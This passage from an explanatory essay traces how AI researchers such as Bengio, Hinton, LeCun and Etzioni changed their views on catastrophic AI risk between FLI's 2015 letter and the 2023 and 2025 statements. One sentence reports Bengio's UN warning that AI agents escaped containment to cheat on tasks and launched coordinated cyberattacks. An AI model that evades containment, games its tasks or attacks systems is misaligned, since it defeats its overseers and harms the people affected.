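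None of these figures can simply be applied to 2015. Neither the 2016 survey nor FLI's first open letter addressed whether to slow AI development, so there is no earlier number to compare with the 2026 result. The pool of researchers had also changed. The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years. If this was also true in 2023, more than half of that year's respondents had started after the Puerto Rico conference. Those respondents were also judging much more capable systems than any available in 2015.

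Opinion may have changed even though the median stayed at 5%, because newcomers could have become more worried while older researchers became less so, or the reverse. Nearly half of the machine learning researchers who answered in 2016 already wanted more safety research, so concern in 2026 did not necessarily replace indifference in 2015, even though Sandle wrote that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

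## What the signatories and listed researchers said later

A signature or quotation from 2015 did not always record a settled belief. Russell said much the same thing in later years, but Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known signers of FLI's letter, announced in 2023 that they had changed their minds. Both recalled thinking until recently that machines smarter than people were decades away.

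### Bengio

Bengio signed FLI's letter in January 2015. In the March issue of Popular Science, he complained about people who believed "these claims of extreme danger to humanity". Someone who had seen only his signature could have wrongly assumed that he believed those claims too.

His later account explains how he could do both. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he recalled having been glad that some people studied AI safety but "quite content" to carry on with his own work. He had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". Of the five levels of concern, he had accepted level 4 (research should start now) without being much troubled by level 3 (the chance of catastrophe is not negligible), a view that was compatible with FLI's letter.

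He was describing the years around 2019, when he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but his remarks to Popular Science suggest that he was no more worried in 2015. The draft made him more aware of a possible existential risk, and he understood the argument intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was, on balance, on a good path.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main thing missing. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this without a fundamentally new design. He had also spent over two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

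He also took up Hinton's argument that superhuman AI would follow automatically from human-level AI, because computers can share what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second.

Bengio signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him as saying in April 2023 that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". So he probably became willing to sign such a letter after early 2022, at least seven years after he signed the first letter.

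Bengio's first signature may still have reflected some curiosity. In June 2023, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, though this doesn't show that he expected a catastrophe.

Bengio's view continued to change after 2023. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he had become more optimistic about a technical fix, an AI with no goals of its own that only makes honest predictions and could help oversee other systems. In September he warned in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks.

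In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter published in Transformer on 8 October, he urged staff who truly put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He accepted that they had real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with their aim of releasing the next model.

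In 2015 he had worried that frightening claims would put students off AI, but now he was asking people he had trained to quit some of the best-known AI employers. He had an interest in the outcome, since he had founded LawZero, a non-profit that was looking for staff. LawZero also gave him hope, and he wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI under human control.

Bengio judged his earlier self more harshly in the October letter than in the 2023 essay. He wrote that he had minimised colleagues' warnings and fallen into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue the work he loved. His printed remarks from 2015 support the basic account, though people who have changed their minds may exaggerate how blind they used to be.

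### Hinton

Hinton's views changed as sharply, but the change is harder to check against anything he said in 2015. Metz (2023) reported in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the harm AI might do. Brown reported for MIT Sloan that Hinton's age was another reason.

In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Geoffrey Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become smarter than people. He had previously thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Like Walsh's similar forecast, that earlier estimate does not by itself show whether he was worried in 2015.

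Hinton's remarks at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, held on 9–11 November according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026), are more revealing. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he admitted that he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now thought that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

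Field paraphrased the admission, and it covered Hinton's whole career, so it is only a loose guide to what he thought when he signed the first letter in 2015. If it is even roughly right, he thought superintelligence was far off and probably welcome, and did not sign out of fear of it.

Hinton told the Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* in 2014, a few months before Hinton signed the letter that Bostrom also signed.

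Hinton and Bengio were also asking for much more specific measures by then. In October 2026, they joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### LeCun and Etzioni

LeCun also signed the 2015 letter, but in May 2023, as Hinton was giving his warnings, LeCun predicted "a new renaissance for humanity". AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* also quotes him as completely disagreeing with the idea that machines will dominate people just because they are smarter.

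That answers only part of the argument, since Bostrom and Russell were worried about capable machines with badly chosen goals, not about intelligence alone. It does show that LeCun was still unpersuaded after seeing the chatbots that alarmed Bengio. It is also more than three years old, so it may not reflect his view in late 2026.

Etzioni was dismissive in 2015 and 2016 but more open to changing his mind. He told The New Yorker in November 2015 that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. He granted that the field would one day have to face profound philosophical questions. He had once explored them in a short paper but decided they were too remote to think about productively. When asked whether the sceptics might be wrong, he did not rule it out and said, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence."

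The ten-year period in Etzioni's forecast ended in November 2025. By August 2023, Bengio already thought the best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni's forecast looks poor by that standard, though he might not accept the standard or see it as a reason to fear extinction. He said evidence could change his mind, so his old quotations are a weak guide to his current opinion.

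### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, signed in May 2023, was a single 22-word sentence calling for a global effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and to produce evidence of how many shared them. They chose words that an unworried person would find hard to sign. FLI, by contrast, had written its 2015 letter to win support for research.

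FLI returned in October 2025 with a Statement on Superintelligence. The table compares the three texts.

| | FLI letter, January 2015 | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | FLI statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | "Potential pitfalls" | Extinction | A range of concerns, up to extinction |
| Request | More research | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it |
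| What a signature suggests about fear of extinction | Very little | A good deal | Less than the request implies |

Although the 2025 text is the most drastic of the three, a signatory could have wanted a prohibition to protect jobs without fearing human extinction, which explains the last cell. The preamble, quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, states only that the pursuit of superintelligence "has raised concerns", ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to "even potential human extinction".

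Signers disagreed about what the statement asked for. One described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell, who also signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Daily Beast, 2025). George and Tilli had disagreed about the 2015 letter in much the same way.

The 2023 sentence is better evidence of belief, but it gives no probability and does not describe how AI might cause extinction. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could sign it while doubting that superintelligence is possible (level 1). When two students asked Moshe Vardi why he had signed the pause letter, he said "doomsday is not upon us." He is also listed on the Center for AI Safety's page. He could have thought extinction was very unlikely but still worth a global effort to prevent.

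In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an opposing letter declaring that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity". Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*, counted more than 1,370 signers, including business founders, chief executives and academics, most of them based in the UK. That was nearly four times the 350 or so who first signed the extinction statement, but the larger count is no better evidence of expert opinion than FLI's 8,000 signers were. The BCS signers also wanted strong regulation and international collaboration, so the two groups partly agreed on what to do despite disagreeing about the danger.

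### Who signed again

At least 28 of the 86 people FLI listed as prominent signers of the letter by Russell and colleagues were also on the Center for AI Safety's page by October 2024. They include Bengio, Hinton, Hassabis, Norvig and Sutskever. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09, signed as well, although in 2015 Selman had played down the danger of an AI takeover.

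The other 58 did not necessarily disagree. Hawking had died in 2018. Some people never hear about a statement, dislike one word in it or worry about how their employer would react. Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023, though he left Google weeks later to warn the public. Thirteen of the 86 had worked at MIRI or Bostrom's institute or had founded CSER, and five of them, including Bostrom, are missing from the 2023 page.

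In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute named Bengio, Hinton and Russell as signatories of the October 2025 statement, which had almost 65,000 signatures at the time. It also named Steve Wozniak, another signatory from 2015.

### The ten people on Alexander's list

The next table applies the same check to the ten living researchers on the list Alexander published on Slate Star Codex. The 2015 column covers only FLI's 86 prominent names. A dash means the organisers' pages do not confirm a signature, not that the person refused.

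| Person | 2015 letter | 2023 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Shane Legg | Signed | Signed | – |
| Steve Omohundro | Signed | Signed | – |
| David McAllester | – | Signed | – |
| Murray Shanahan | Signed | – | – |
| Andrew Davison | Signed | – | – |
| Marcus Hutter | – | – | – |
| Hans Moravec | – | – | – |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | – | – | – |
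| Richard Sutton | – | – | – |

The dashes for Marcus Hutter and Sutton are easy to get wrong. The Hutter who signed in 2023 is Frank Hutter of Freiburg. Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, also signed, but his signature isn't evidence of Sutton's opinion.

Russell has been the most consistent of the ten. He told The New Yorker in 2015 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved the problems Bostrom described were not real, and ten years later he wanted developers to meet safety requirements before building superintelligence. Legg was also consistent, calling AI the century's greatest risk in 2011 and later signing the extinction statement as chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. He evidently did not think the danger was a reason to stop working on artificial general intelligence, so anyone who assumes that worried researchers want a halt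 would misread his record.

Sutton's 2015 talk does not fully match either later statement. He wanted legal and political mechanisms to make the arrival of superhuman AI go well, which is compatible with reducing the risk of extinction. But he had called the attempt to control such machines a kind of slavery, whereas the 2025 signers wanted no superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built "safely and controllably". His objection to control would give him a reason to reject that demand even if he feared a catastrophe, so the absence of his name does not show which camp he belongs to.

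Schmidhuber's position also needs careful interpretation. In 2015 he said only that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. Endorsing either later statement requires much more than that, and a person can find a colleague's concerns reasonable for years without wanting to make them a global priority. The same goes for Shanahan and Davison, whose 2015 signatures committed them to very little.

Being on Alexander's list was a poor predictor of signing in 2023. Four of his ten signed, as did at least two (Bengio and Horvitz) of the nine people whom Sofge, Sherman and Naam had presented as unworried. If those six signatures had been distributed at random among the 19 people, four or more of Alexander's ten would have signed about 37% of the time.

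People's own earlier statements better predicted who signed. Russell, McAllester and Legg, the three who had clearly described a catastrophic risk in their own words, all signed, as did only one of the other seven. If four of the ten had signed at random, all three would have been among them about one time in 30. The sample is tiny and the comparison was chosen after the results were known, so this is only suggestive evidence that reading the quotations is more informative than counting the names.

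### Early concern or mild agreement

Hinton and Bengio are both on FLI's old list, but their own accounts contradict the conclusion a later reader could draw from it, that the field's leaders had been warning about AI risk since 2015. Bengio said ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, and neither existed when he signed.

The mistake is easy to show with invented numbers. Let *w* be the share of signers who were worried in 2015 and *c* the share of the unworried who became worried later. If nobody stopped worrying, the probability that a signer who is worried now was already worried in 2015 is

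*w* ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *c*)

The more signers an event like the release of ChatGPT converts, the weaker their present worry is as evidence of what they thought in 2015. Suppose that a quarter of the signers were worried when they signed and that a third of the rest became worried later. Half of the signers would now be worried, but only half of those would have been worried in 2015. If two-thirds of the rest had become worried, only a third of the signers who are worried now would have been worried in 2015.

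For Russell and Legg, the names from 2015 were early signs of real concern, but the evidence for this is what they said elsewhere. For Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Etzioni, the names are much better read as mild agreement that more research was worth doing, among people who later took different positions. This reading also fits what The New Yorker found in November 2015. A growing number of researchers suspected that the deep questions might be worth addressing, but most were occupied with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom feared that these nearer problems would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

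None of the four researchers went from worried to calm. Bengio and Hinton became much more worried, while LeCun was unworried in 2015 and still unworried in 2023.

The argument continued after some researchers changed their views. Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that AI researchers disagreed about what would happen, according to openparliament.ca. By November 2026 he was telling CBS News (2026) that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

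Bengio's account also complicates Russell's report that senior researchers were privately worried. Bengio was a senior researcher who knew the argument, but he said he had been "somehow looking the other way". He had avoided becoming worried rather than hidden a worry, so a confidential survey in 2015 would probably have recorded him, correctly, as unworried.
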